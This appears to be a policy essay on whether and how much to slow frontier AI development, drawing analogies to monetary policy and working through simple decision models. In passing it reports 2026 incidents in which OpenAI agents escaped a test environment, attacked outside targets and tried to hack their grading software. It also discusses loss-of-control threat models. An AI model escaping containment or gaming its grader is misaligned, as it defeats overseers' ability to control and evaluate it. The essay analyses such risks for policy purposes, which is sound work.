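Anthropic's approach to pausing shifted during the year. In June it asked for a coordinated, verifiable option to slow down, and warned that countries that ignored a pause could take the lead. In November it delayed its own training without waiting for others to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

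Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. The company has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

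Anthropic also adopted a small version of the age limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover about 8 percent of each cycle, while a nine-month age limit would keep its researchers one or two generations behind.

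### Estimating a mean and a spread

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work and restart it while competitors carry on, which matters for any policy that depends on being able to correct course. How much they slowed the industry is uncertain. Even a complete two-week stop would reduce a company's progress over a year by only about 4 percent, and a complete six-week stop by about 12 percent. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace. The actual stops were partial, and OpenAI had been training again for at least a month when Anthropic's delay began. One company's pause might also push its rivals to speed up or encourage them to slow down, and nobody has measured which happened.

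The effect on risk is even harder to judge from these episodes. The repairs by OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that extra time improves security. But the companies might have fixed many of the flaws anyway, and a count of 18,000 does not show how many could have led to serious harm. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to weaknesses they had found earlier in the year.

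To apply Brainard's result, policymakers need an average and a standard deviation for the effect of one unit of pacing on the gap between AI and society's ability to manage it. A unit could be a month's delay or a 10 percent cut in research computing. Policymakers could use trials to estimate the effect on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a requirement that companies devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to safety research. If companies began on different dates, evaluators with access to unreleased models could compare those that had started with those that had not. The comparison would be rough because there are so few leading developers, but it would be better than none.

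Evaluators could estimate the size of the rebound after a restart by checking whether OpenAI's models improved faster than usual after October 1, and by doing the same at Anthropic once pretraining begins. Comparing the gap between paused developers and their rivals before and after a pause would show how quickly the rivals catch up. To measure changes in security, companies could let the same outside team attack their systems at the start and end of a pause and publish how often it succeeded.

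No trial can measure the chance of losing control of an AI system that does not exist yet. For that part of the effect, policymakers would have to ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is with and without a particular slowdown. The average difference between the two estimates would give the mean effect, and the forecasters' disagreement and stated doubts would give part of the spread. Their disagreement would not reflect an error they all shared, so the estimated spread would probably be too small. The damped rule does not guarantee protection against such an error.

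## Whether AI has a counterpart to the zero lower bound

Central banks have reason to act early near the zero lower bound because later rate cuts may not be available. An early slowdown of AI has the same justification only if three conditions hold:

1. There is a region in which later action loses its power.
2. Waiting makes it more likely that events enter that region.
3. Early action makes entry less likely or less harmful.

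Interest rates meet all three conditions. A central bank that has cut its rate to zero can't usefully cut further, a weak economy is more likely to need those further cuts, and early easing leaves the economy stronger when the next shock hits.

Without the first condition, policymakers can wait for better evidence and correct their mistakes afterward. Without the second, taking a step early has no advantage over taking it a year later. Without the third, a slowdown does not reduce the danger, even if the danger is real and growing. One possible reason is that a rival will reach the same point on the same date.

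### Progress that outruns institutions

Governments take time to notice a problem, agree on a rule and enforce it. METR took eleven weeks just to examine one company's research. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building governments' capacity to oversee AI, warns that regulators designed for slower technologies struggle to keep up and that delay has its own risks.

This could create a region where policy loses power, depending on the pace of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that a clear warning sign will appear before AI becomes dangerous, and that getting from the sign to the danger would take two years at today's pace.

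| When the warning appears | Time left if the pace is steady | Time left if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | 15 months |
| In 6 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| In 12 months | 24 months | 9 months |
| In 24 months | 24 months | 5 months |

If regulators need a year to respond, they always have enough time in the steady world, but in the accelerating world they are too late if the warning comes more than about six months from now. So this candidate passes the first two parts of the test only if AI progress is accelerating itself, and current evidence does not settle whether it is.

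It can pass the third part in two ways. A slowdown that held the pace at today's level would preserve the full 24 months. Alternatively, regulators could learn to respond in six months instead of twelve, which would let them act in time on any warning that came within the next 21 months or so. This preparation is also a form of insurance, and it doesn't delay any useful technology. *Radical Optionality* bases its case for preparation partly on a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and on profound uncertainty about what such systems could do.

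The boundary of this region therefore depends on who has to act. A company can stop a training run within days, as OpenAI did in 2026. A government with standing legal powers might need weeks, and an international agreement could take years.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Loss of control over AI systems would meet the first condition almost by definition. If people could no longer correct or shut down a system, a later decision to slow its development would achieve little. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase this risk. Jack Clark, one of its founders, says nobody could sensibly think the technology is free of risk. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, also calls building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance, so delay would mean forgoing benefits.

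The other two conditions are less certain. Waiting raises the danger if AI advances faster than researchers learn to control it. If safety research keeps up, another year of progress may be no riskier than the last. An early slowdown helps only if researchers use the extra time well and less careful developers don't take the lead.

The incidents of 2026 are evidence on both sides. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside companies, so developers can lose control of a model before releasing it. But people noticed, stopped the systems and repaired many of the flaws, so these failures were reversible. They don't show whether people could recover from a similar failure by a much more capable system.

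### Learning by doing and lab learning

A slowdown may also slow learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines this in a two-period model. A planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each period, from not at all to fully. Full adoption brings a benefit B per period. With probability q, AI turns out to be harmful and also causes damage D, which is larger than B. Partial adoption reduces both proportionally.

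In the main version, people discover harm only by using AI, which Gans calls learning by doing. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of adoption, x, so full adoption reveals for certain whether AI is harmful.

Suppose first that society can reverse adoption. Full adoption gives B − qD in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps AI if it proved safe and abandons it otherwise. With δ as the weight on the second period, the total is

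B − qD + δ(1 − q)B

This is positive if q is below (1 + δ)B/(D + δB). (The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus.) If the damage is three times the benefit and both periods count equally, the planner should adopt AI fully whenever the chance of harm is below 50 percent. Without learning, the limit would be 33 percent. A planner who expects AI to do more harm than good may therefore still want to adopt it for a while to learn whether it is harmful.

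Now suppose society can't reverse adoption. If the planner goes on to full adoption in the second period unless harm appears, the expected payoff is

(x + δ)(B − qD) + δq(D − B)x(1 − x)

The second term is the value of learning. The planner discovers harm with probability qx, but can then avoid it only on the part of society that hasn't adopted AI yet, 1 − x. Taken alone, this term is largest when half of society adopts AI at first. Adding the first term, the best share is

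x = ½ + (B − qD) / (2δq(D − B))

provided this lies between 0 and 1 and adopting AI is worthwhile at all.

Gans contrasts this with lab learning, in which time and testing reveal harm without any adoption. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period when the damage is three times the benefit, both periods count equally, and a laboratory detects harm with 80 percent probability.

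| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chance to learn is the clearest reason to wait when laboratory research can reveal the harm and society can't reverse adoption. In the second row, adoption then falls from full to none. If people can learn only by using AI and can't reverse adoption, the chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious but can lead a mild pessimist to adopt more than they would without that chance.

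The kind of learning needed depends on the harm. Gans observes that lab testing works for drugs and building codes but may miss changes in people's behavior, such as how students respond to AI that writes essays. Understanding harm to jobs or education therefore requires some learning by doing. Developers can discover much of what matters about self-acceleration in their own laboratories before the public uses a model, so pacing frontier research would lose less learning by doing than limiting adoption would. People could also keep using existing models and learning from them.

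Gans designed the model for harms such as job losses and misinformation, which grow with adoption, so a small trial does little damage. Loss of control, however, might start with a single system that no customer has used. Greater damage would also lower the limit for full adoption in the reversible case, from 50 percent to about 2 percent if the damage were 100 times the benefit.

### An industry too powerful to regulate

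Reversal might fall between Gans's two extremes, becoming harder as AI spreads. Callander gives a political reason in *Regulating AI* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter. He accepts that people learn about AI by using it, but argues that the industry gains political power as it grows. By the time policymakers know which rules they need, companies may be able to block those rules.

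The industry's power depends on how many votes it can influence, how much the public sympathizes with it, how much money it has and where its voters live. Callander cites cryptocurrency as a warning, since its companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections. The first companies to succeed can also lobby for technical standards that favor their own approach. Later entrants then copy that approach, and safer designs may never be tried.

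Callander uses no equations, but the argument can be expressed in Gans's model. Suppose the chance that the industry blocks a reversal equals its share of adoption in the first period. With a 30 percent chance of harm and the other numbers from the table, the best first-period share is 62 percent, compared with 100 percent if reversal is always possible and 58 percent if it never is. If political safeguards halved the industry's chance of blocking a reversal, the best share would rise to 88 percent.

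This is close to Callander's conclusion that society can let the industry flourish if it keeps market power from becoming political power. One proposal is to give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong. Another is to separate the parts of the industry that have the most money from those that have many jobs and public sympathy. Callander hopes that companies in a divided industry would also compete to tell policymakers what they know about harm. But Callander cites earlier work with Li, which found that companies have reasons to hide such information and that more market competition makes it harder to extract.

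This candidate only weakly passes the first part of the test. Governments have imposed safety rules on established industries before, including meatpacking, mining and aviation. Callander points out that the United States created its consumer finance regulator only after the malpractice of the 2000s. Policymakers can regain the power they lost after a disaster, but by then people have already been harmed.

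The second condition looks stronger, since waiting lets the industry grow. But the early action that meets the third condition is to create an agency or change the industry's structure. Slowing research might even make the problem worse. For example, requiring companies to devote most of their computing power to customers would slow progress but could increase their revenue and the number of people who depend on them.

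### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any sudden threshold lies ahead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea of a "fast takeoff." They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to use those products, and each step has its own limits on how fast it can go. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. An AI program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have needed more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

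If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, faster AI research would not necessarily outpace institutions, because society would still take decades to absorb the results. They also expect people to stay in control through audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and limits on what AI systems can access. Companies have a commercial reason to use these controls, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

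They describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions with disastrous results, as a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the doubt. Astronomers could take those measurements safely and years in advance, but waiting for the answer about AI is safe only if researchers find it before the harm occurs.

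The essay does allow that regulators could be too late if adoption is very rapid. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no example of this in consequential tasks, and they recommended tracking how fast people adopt new applications. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal and saw its risks as a reason for extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. There they added an exception to the argument from slow adoption, acknowledging that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI before using it to do harm.

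Narayanan (2026) says in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but denies that any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. New medicines, for instance, often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. Narayanan's team also found that AI agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability, which includes consistency and safe failure, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

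This evidence is more persuasive about jobs and economic growth than about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risk arises when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. OpenAI's July incident is hard to fit into that division, because the models were still in a test environment. Counting any system with a route to the internet as deployed would make much of AI research deployment, and the long delays before adoption would no longer offer protection. A forum reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects more generally that impacts may be gradual at first but not stay that way.

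Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the method behind most of this comparison. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise models, and that estimates vary by orders of magnitude. If they are right, policymakers can't calculate a meaningful expected loss from a threshold, but they could still look for steps that help whether or not one exists. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They call this approach resilience and want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

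They oppose limits on who may build powerful AI, because such limits concentrate power and fail completely once someone gets around them. In the May essay they estimate that keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading could gain a few months at most. They also think that good testing of models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare. So even in their view a short delay can have some value, but only alongside work on defenses.

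### A floor that banks can see

A central bank knows roughly where the zero lower bound is, so it knows about how much room it has left for ordinary rate cuts. Nobody can similarly measure how close AI is to a comparable threshold, and the threshold may not exist. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, summarizes one of them with the line "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts."

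An invisible threshold makes experience harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a dangerous threshold exists, and if it does, it is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps in AI capability. The first step has a 5 percent chance of crossing it. After five safe steps, the chance that the threshold exists has fallen to 33 percent, but the chance that the next step crosses it has risen to almost 7 percent. Skeptics could rightly say that the safe steps are evidence for their view, even though the next step is more dangerous than the first was. The rise in risk depends on the assumption that the threshold, if it exists, lies within the ten steps.

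Central banks have also cut rates to zero and later raised them again, as the Fed has done twice since 2008, so economists can study how the bound affected output and which substitutes for rate cuts helped. Nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an advanced AI system, and we might not be able to recover from such a loss and learn from it.

At the zero lower bound, a central bank can no longer use its main tool, cutting interest rates. A government can order a halt to AI training at any level of capability, but the order may come too late or may not affect a system already out of control. Of the possible counterparts to the bound, only the political one closely resembles the loss of a tool, because lawmakers could lose the votes they need to impose a halt.

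A central bank also sets its own policy rate, while no single body controls the pace of AI. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of the next and pauses for six months. If its rivals continue at their usual pace, they reach its level after three months, and the frontier is then three months behind where it would have been. One company can therefore delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead, however long it pauses. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that stopped all of them could delay the frontier longer, perhaps by about a year, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long Chinese developers would need to catch up. For a longer delay, the United States would need China's cooperation.

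## How large an early step should be when both arguments apply

An early slowdown of AI may protect against a danger that later action could not contain, which is a reason to start now. But nobody knows how well a slowdown would work, and that uncertainty favors a smaller one. A policymaker who accepts both points can weigh them by adding uncertainty about the policy's effect to the earlier example of a central bank near the zero lower bound.

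### Combining the two arguments

In that example, there was a 20 percent chance of a shock that later rate cuts could not fully offset, leaving a shortfall of 3. Early easing of e units did e² of harm and reduced the shortfall by e. The same invented numbers can illustrate the AI case. The early step is a slowdown, and its harm is the delay in AI's benefits. The shortfall is the part of the danger that governments and companies could no longer deal with once it became obvious.

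Let p be the chance that later action falls short, and let each unit of the step reduce the shortfall by an uncertain amount b. Writing E[b] for the average of b and E[b²] for the average of its square,

expected loss = e² + p(9 − 6e·E[b] + e²·E[b²])

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to e is zero:

2e − 6p·E[b] + 2pe·E[b²] = 0

Solving for e gives the best step:

e = 3p·E[b] / (1 + p·E[b²])

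If p is 0.2 and b is surely 1, the best step is 0.50, as it was for the central bank. Now suppose the slowdown has a 75 percent chance of working (b = 1) and otherwise backfires (b = −0.5), perhaps because less careful developers take the lead. The average of b is then 0.625, the average of b² is 0.8125, and the best step is 0.32. The table shows other cases. With p at 0.2, doing nothing gives an expected loss of 1.80.

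| Chance that the step works | Average effect | Best step if p is 0.2 | Expected loss at that step | Best step if p is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.78 | 0.29 |
| 33⅓% | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 |

If the effect of an early step is uncertain, the step taken as insurance should be smaller, but it should be dropped entirely only if it does no good on average. Here that happens when the chance that the step works falls to one third. In every row but the last, the step should be larger when the danger is greater.

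The one-third mark depends on how much harm a failed slowdown does. If a failure did as much harm as a success did good, the step would need better than even odds. If a failure had no effect, any chance of success would justify at least a small step. So policymakers need to know how likely a slowdown is to fail and how much harm, if any, a failure would do.

The benefit of the step shrinks faster than its size. At even odds, the best step is still about a quarter of its full size, but it lowers the expected loss by only about 1 percent. A policymaker who thinks the odds are close to even therefore loses very little by leaving the slowdown out.

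Brainard's result explains only a small part of the reduction from 0.50 to 0.32. Most of it comes from the lower average value of b. If b were known to be exactly 0.625, the best step would be 0.35, and uncertainty about b cuts that by about 7 percent. In Brainard's original problem, the same average and spread would cut the response by slightly more than half. The cut is smaller here because the cost of delay already keeps the step well below the shortfall of 3, so there is little danger of overshooting. If the shortfall did ten times as much harm, the best step would be 1.43, about a third smaller than if b were known to be 0.625. Brainard's caution therefore matters more for a drastic slowdown than for a mild one.

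The value of b matters only in futures where later action falls short, because the others have no shortfall to reduce. An age limit on the models used for research can therefore have a high b even if it does little at today's pace, while a slowdown that rivals would respect in calm times but abandon in a race has a low b.

If doubt about p is unrelated to doubt about b, the size of the step depends on the average estimate of p, not on how uncertain that estimate is. A policymaker who thinks p is equally likely to be 5 percent or 35 percent should act as though it were 20 percent. Disagreement among forecasters about the danger is therefore not in itself a reason for a smaller step.

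### What the model leaves out

Under the squared loss, a larger shortfall is always worse, but some catastrophes have a fixed size. If people permanently lost control of AI, the size of the shortfall in their defenses would hardly matter. A slowdown could then help only by making the catastrophe less likely.

In the earlier central-bank example, each unit of early action lowered a 20 percent chance of a loss of 9 by 5 percentage points. Suppose instead that the step has a 75 percent chance of working this way and otherwise backfires, with each unit raising the chance of the loss by 2.5 points. The average reduction is then about 3.1 points per unit and the best step is 0.14, the same as if the reduction were certain to be 3.1 points. Brainard's attenuation disappears because a policymaker cannot overshoot by making a catastrophe too unlikely. The step must still do some good on average, but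 its size is now proportional to the loss from the catastrophe, and people's estimates of that loss differ enormously.

The model also has one decision-maker, whereas in practice companies and countries decide separately. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 and China's *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A company or country that slows down bears the whole burden but receives only part of the benefit. If it counted only a fifth of the benefit, its best step would fall from 0.32 to 0.07. The best step for everyone together would still be 0.32, which is a reason for laws and agreements that spread the burden.

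### Pacing now

The case for slowing AI now depends on a substantial chance that later action will fall short and on the slowdown doing real good. In September, Amodei (2026) argued for both in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could control an internet-wide network of hijacked computers (a botnet) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

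Amodei thought that calls to slow AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Current models show such behavior, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In the model, this means that b was close to zero in 2023 and has since risen. A slowdown that was once useless can therefore become worthwhile, even if the danger it guards against stays the same.

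Amodei's own position changed quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explained that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can keep an unsafe plane from flying. But on stronger measures he wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." Three months later he was calling for slower progress. He may have been right to change his mind after the events of the summer, but a legislature that had followed his June advice would have needed to start again in September.

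The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that because laws take time, companies should set standards together in the meantime. In November he proposed a law with five elements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a much more capable model to build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, which would give people time to study the new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Regulators could also stop companies from training or using models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that his essay gives no values for these thresholds.

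Anthropic's measures, such as its 14-day wait, are experiments rather than permanent commitments. Experiments suit a policymaker who is unsure of b, because they involve little sacrifice and can end if they do harm.

The evidence for Amodei's first premise is mixed. METR's findings at Anthropic support the claim of faster progress, but they do not show that later action would fail. The forecast of a botnet within 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own judgment.

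His second premise, that the time would do real good, depends on what companies and regulators do with it. Weak checks on companies lower the average effect of a slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports many of the proposals but doubts that they would constrain companies much. Companies already test their models, and one that wanted to game a mandatory risk report probably could unless someone independent judged it. Zvi also says that outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

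Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. The answer would clarify Amodei's claim that a pause is both infeasible and undesirable. If he objects because rivals would continue, he doubts that a pause would work, and a verifiable agreement could address that doubt. If he would object even to a universal pause, he is concerned about what would be lost by pausing.

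Some lawmakers think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban needs a stronger premise than a slowdown, because its supporters have to believe that no realistic amount of extra research would make such systems safe enough, or that the benefits would never justify the remaining risk.

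### Waiting until the problem takes shape

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in 2025 for waiting before taking large steps, although he thinks AI can cause harm. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, he predicted that AI-assisted hacking would be a real problem by about the end of 2026.

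Ball's case against early rules depends on his view that they would be poorly designed and hard to undo. He thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology or its economics to write good ones. A law against rogue AI might hurt open-source developers and leave a few companies with too much power, which he considers the greater danger. Once a law exists, people and institutions adapt to it, so premature rules might "bring about the world that we do not want."

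The model can include this kind of lock-in by assuming that a slowdown cannot be repealed, so its cost recurs in five periods instead of one while its benefit stays the same. If the slowdown has a 75 percent chance of working, the best step then falls from 0.32 to 0.07. A law that expired after one period would avoid this, provided legislators did not renew it out of habit.

Like Greenspan in 1996, Ball waited for a specific sign. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because he thought models could not yet reason well enough to pose catastrophic risks soon. He said publicly that he would reconsider if models learned to reflect on a problem and catch their own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 model could do this, and a year later he supported the bill's successor, SB 53. But SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their safety practices, so his example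 does not show how quickly a government could impose a slowdown.

Waiting has a clear advantage if it reveals whether a slowdown would work. In the 75 percent case with p at 0.2, policymakers who learn this before the danger arrives would take a step of 0.50 if a slowdown works and none if it doesn't, which lowers the expected loss by 0.225 on average. Acting now, without knowing, lowers it by only 0.12. But policymakers who wait may act too late, and if the chance of that exceeds 46 percent, acting now is better. If waiting reveals nothing, even a small chance of being too late makes acting now better.

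Waiting for evidence makes sense only if useful evidence is likely to appear. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that it will without government help. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And a good record can mislead, as when nine successful launches of the space shuttle Challenger led engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth.

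Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more proof in order to delay regulation. This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong to ask. Ball's point about badly designed rules would hold even if an AI company made it for selfish reasons.

Their proposed remedy distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register models and report incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, from independent risk assessments to protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the United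 States had fully adopted only one of them, a government AI institute.

Ball's support for SB 53 suggests that he could agree with Casper and colleagues on many points. Both would allow some light rules now, but neither position settles how strong the evidence must be before a government imposes a burdensome restriction.

### Building the ability to pace

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a letter on automated AI research. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, it asked the government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter called for the ability to slow down but did not ask companies to stop anything. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages supporting it.

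Fist and Khan take the letter's concerns seriously but think the evidence is unclear on how much AI speeds up its own progress. They worry that in a crisis, unprepared politicians would adopt a measure as blunt as a recently proposed ban on AI data centers. They propose instead that the government first define which kinds of automated research are too risky, then encourage companies to move people and computing power from that research into safety work and practical uses of AI.

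They list seven goals for preparation:

- Make automated AI research more transparent.
- Improve the government's ability to understand and respond to it.
- Develop a strategy for managing its risks that favors defensive and commercial uses.
- Develop technology for verifying what AI developers are doing.
- Make society more resilient to AI-related harms.
- Extend the American lead, to gain time.
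- Create options for international cooperation.

A reader of their post objected that extending the lead could mean speeding up the research that the government might need to slow. The objection is strong if American companies extend the lead by automating their research faster, but weaker if they do it by protecting their models from theft.

This position requires less confidence in the danger than pacing now does, but it relies on two strong assumptions, that a recognizable warning will come while the tools can still help and that leaders will be willing to use them. If either assumption is wrong, the preparations would do little.

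In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue for preparation without assuming that governments will need to slow AI. They want governments to avoid early restrictions while hiring experts, collecting information, testing models and helping companies guard against theft. Besides the possibility of transformative AI and deep uncertainty about it, their argument assumes that a technology with major military uses will inevitably face some government oversight, and that governments need years to learn to oversee it well. If these last two assumptions are true, governments cannot realistically avoid regulating AI altogether, and a government that delays its preparations will probably regulate badly.

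The direct burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, but never adopted, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

### What preparation is worth

Suppose preparation lets regulators respond sooner, reducing the shortfall in the model from 3 to 2. With p at 0.2 and no slowdown, the expected loss falls from 1.80 to 0.80. The best size for a slowdown with a 75 percent chance of working falls from 0.32 to 0.22. Good preparation is therefore itself a form of insurance, and it can replace part of an early slowdown.

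Preparation can also make a slowdown more worthwhile. If better monitoring raised the chance that a slowdown works from 75 to 90 percent and left the shortfall at 3, the best step would rise from 0.32 to 0.43. A government that prepares may want more pacing or less, depending on what it improves.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money on preparation. They argue that the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would justify the expense. In the model, a 5 percent chance of reducing the shortfall from 3 to 2 lowers the expected loss by 0.05, so the measure is worthwhile if it adds less than that to the loss. This is about half the loss caused by a slowdown of 0.32. Their argument applies to cheap measures that have no effect if they fail, but not to measures that could do serious harm, and they warn governments against counterproductive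 ones.

### When preparation does harm

A government that acquires powers for a future emergency may be tempted to use them too early or for the wrong reasons. Winter and Bullock cite a contract dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for a lawful negotiating position. But in a real emergency, a government might need to take the same actions that this one took or threatened, such as excluding a company from defense supply chains or forcing it to change a model.

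Misuse of the new powers can do harm even if the danger from AI never arrives. In the model, preparation that reduces the shortfall from 3 to 2 lowers the expected loss by 1. If misuse would cause a loss of 9, as much as the uncovered shortfall would, preparation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of misuse by less than about 11 percentage points. Hiring experts and collecting incident reports should easily pass that test, but a broad power to shut down companies might not.

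Winter and Bullock therefore leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals and want elected officials to oversee the agencies. Amodei's June proposal does include a power to block models, but limits it to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It also calls for safeguards against political favoritism. Such limits help only if courts and legislators enforce them.

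Laws can also outlast the conditions they were written for. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so an outdated threshold in a federal law could last for years. Winter and Bullock suggest letting an agency update such definitions, which is faster but gives unelected officials more power. They also suggest rules that restrict nobody until a stated trigger occurs, though someone has to be able to measure the trigger.

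The difficulty of passing laws is also a problem for those who wait, because a government that cannot easily repeal a bad rule may be equally unable to enact a good one quickly. A reader who replied to Ball's essay similarly argued that as AI affects more people and the politics grows more heated, policymakers may learn which rules are sensible just as those rules become harder to pass. Legislators can also write inaction into law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, with no federal rules to replace the state ones, before the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

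Some critics fear that even modest reporting rules will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that they needed to do more. That is too optimistic, since officials can misread reports or use them selectively. But a government without the reports could make the same mistakes and would have less information to correct them.

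Preparation can also create false confidence. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy, and worries that companies will satisfy the law without revealing how they actually manage risk. Regulators need enough skilled staff to notice when this happens. Winter and Bullock report that Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and they consider even the British budget far too small.
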